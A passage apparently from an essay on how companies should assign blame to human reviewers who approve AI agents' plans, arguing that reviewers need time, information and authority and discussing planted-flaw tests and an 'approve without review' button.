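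If a developer needs ten minutes to review a plan properly, she can review six in an hour. A manager who gives her 24 plans an hour has in effect decided that at least 18 will either wait or be approved without a proper review. The manager may have good reasons, but should take responsibility for that decision. Holding the developer responsible for all 24 would let the company claim that a person checked everything, and blame her whenever something went wrong.

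She deserves more of the blame if she had enough time and information and still didn't look, or if she told her colleagues that she had checked the invoices when she hadn't. The agent's supplier may share the blame if the screen hid the change to the customer table.

So before a company holds a reviewer responsible, it should be able to show that she had:

- **time**, measured against how long a careful review takes and not against how many plans are waiting
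- **information**, including the exact action, the limits she set earlier and what the agent hasn't checked
- **authority** to reject or delay a plan without harming her career.

The last of these is the easiest to grant on paper and withhold in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies that overriding the system should not harm the careers of reviewers who have output targets. It also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Planted flaws could provide those cases if reviewers see the answers afterwards.

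Using the same tests to punish people would be a mistake. A score of 3 out of 20 is too uncertain to justify discipline, and frightened reviewers may reject sound plans to protect themselves. Hsu and colleagues say such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

A company could also add a second button, "approve without review". A developer short of time could then let a reversible change through without pretending to have checked it, and the software could send riskier plans to someone else. The company could see from the log how much work goes unchecked, but only if managers don't penalise people for using the button.
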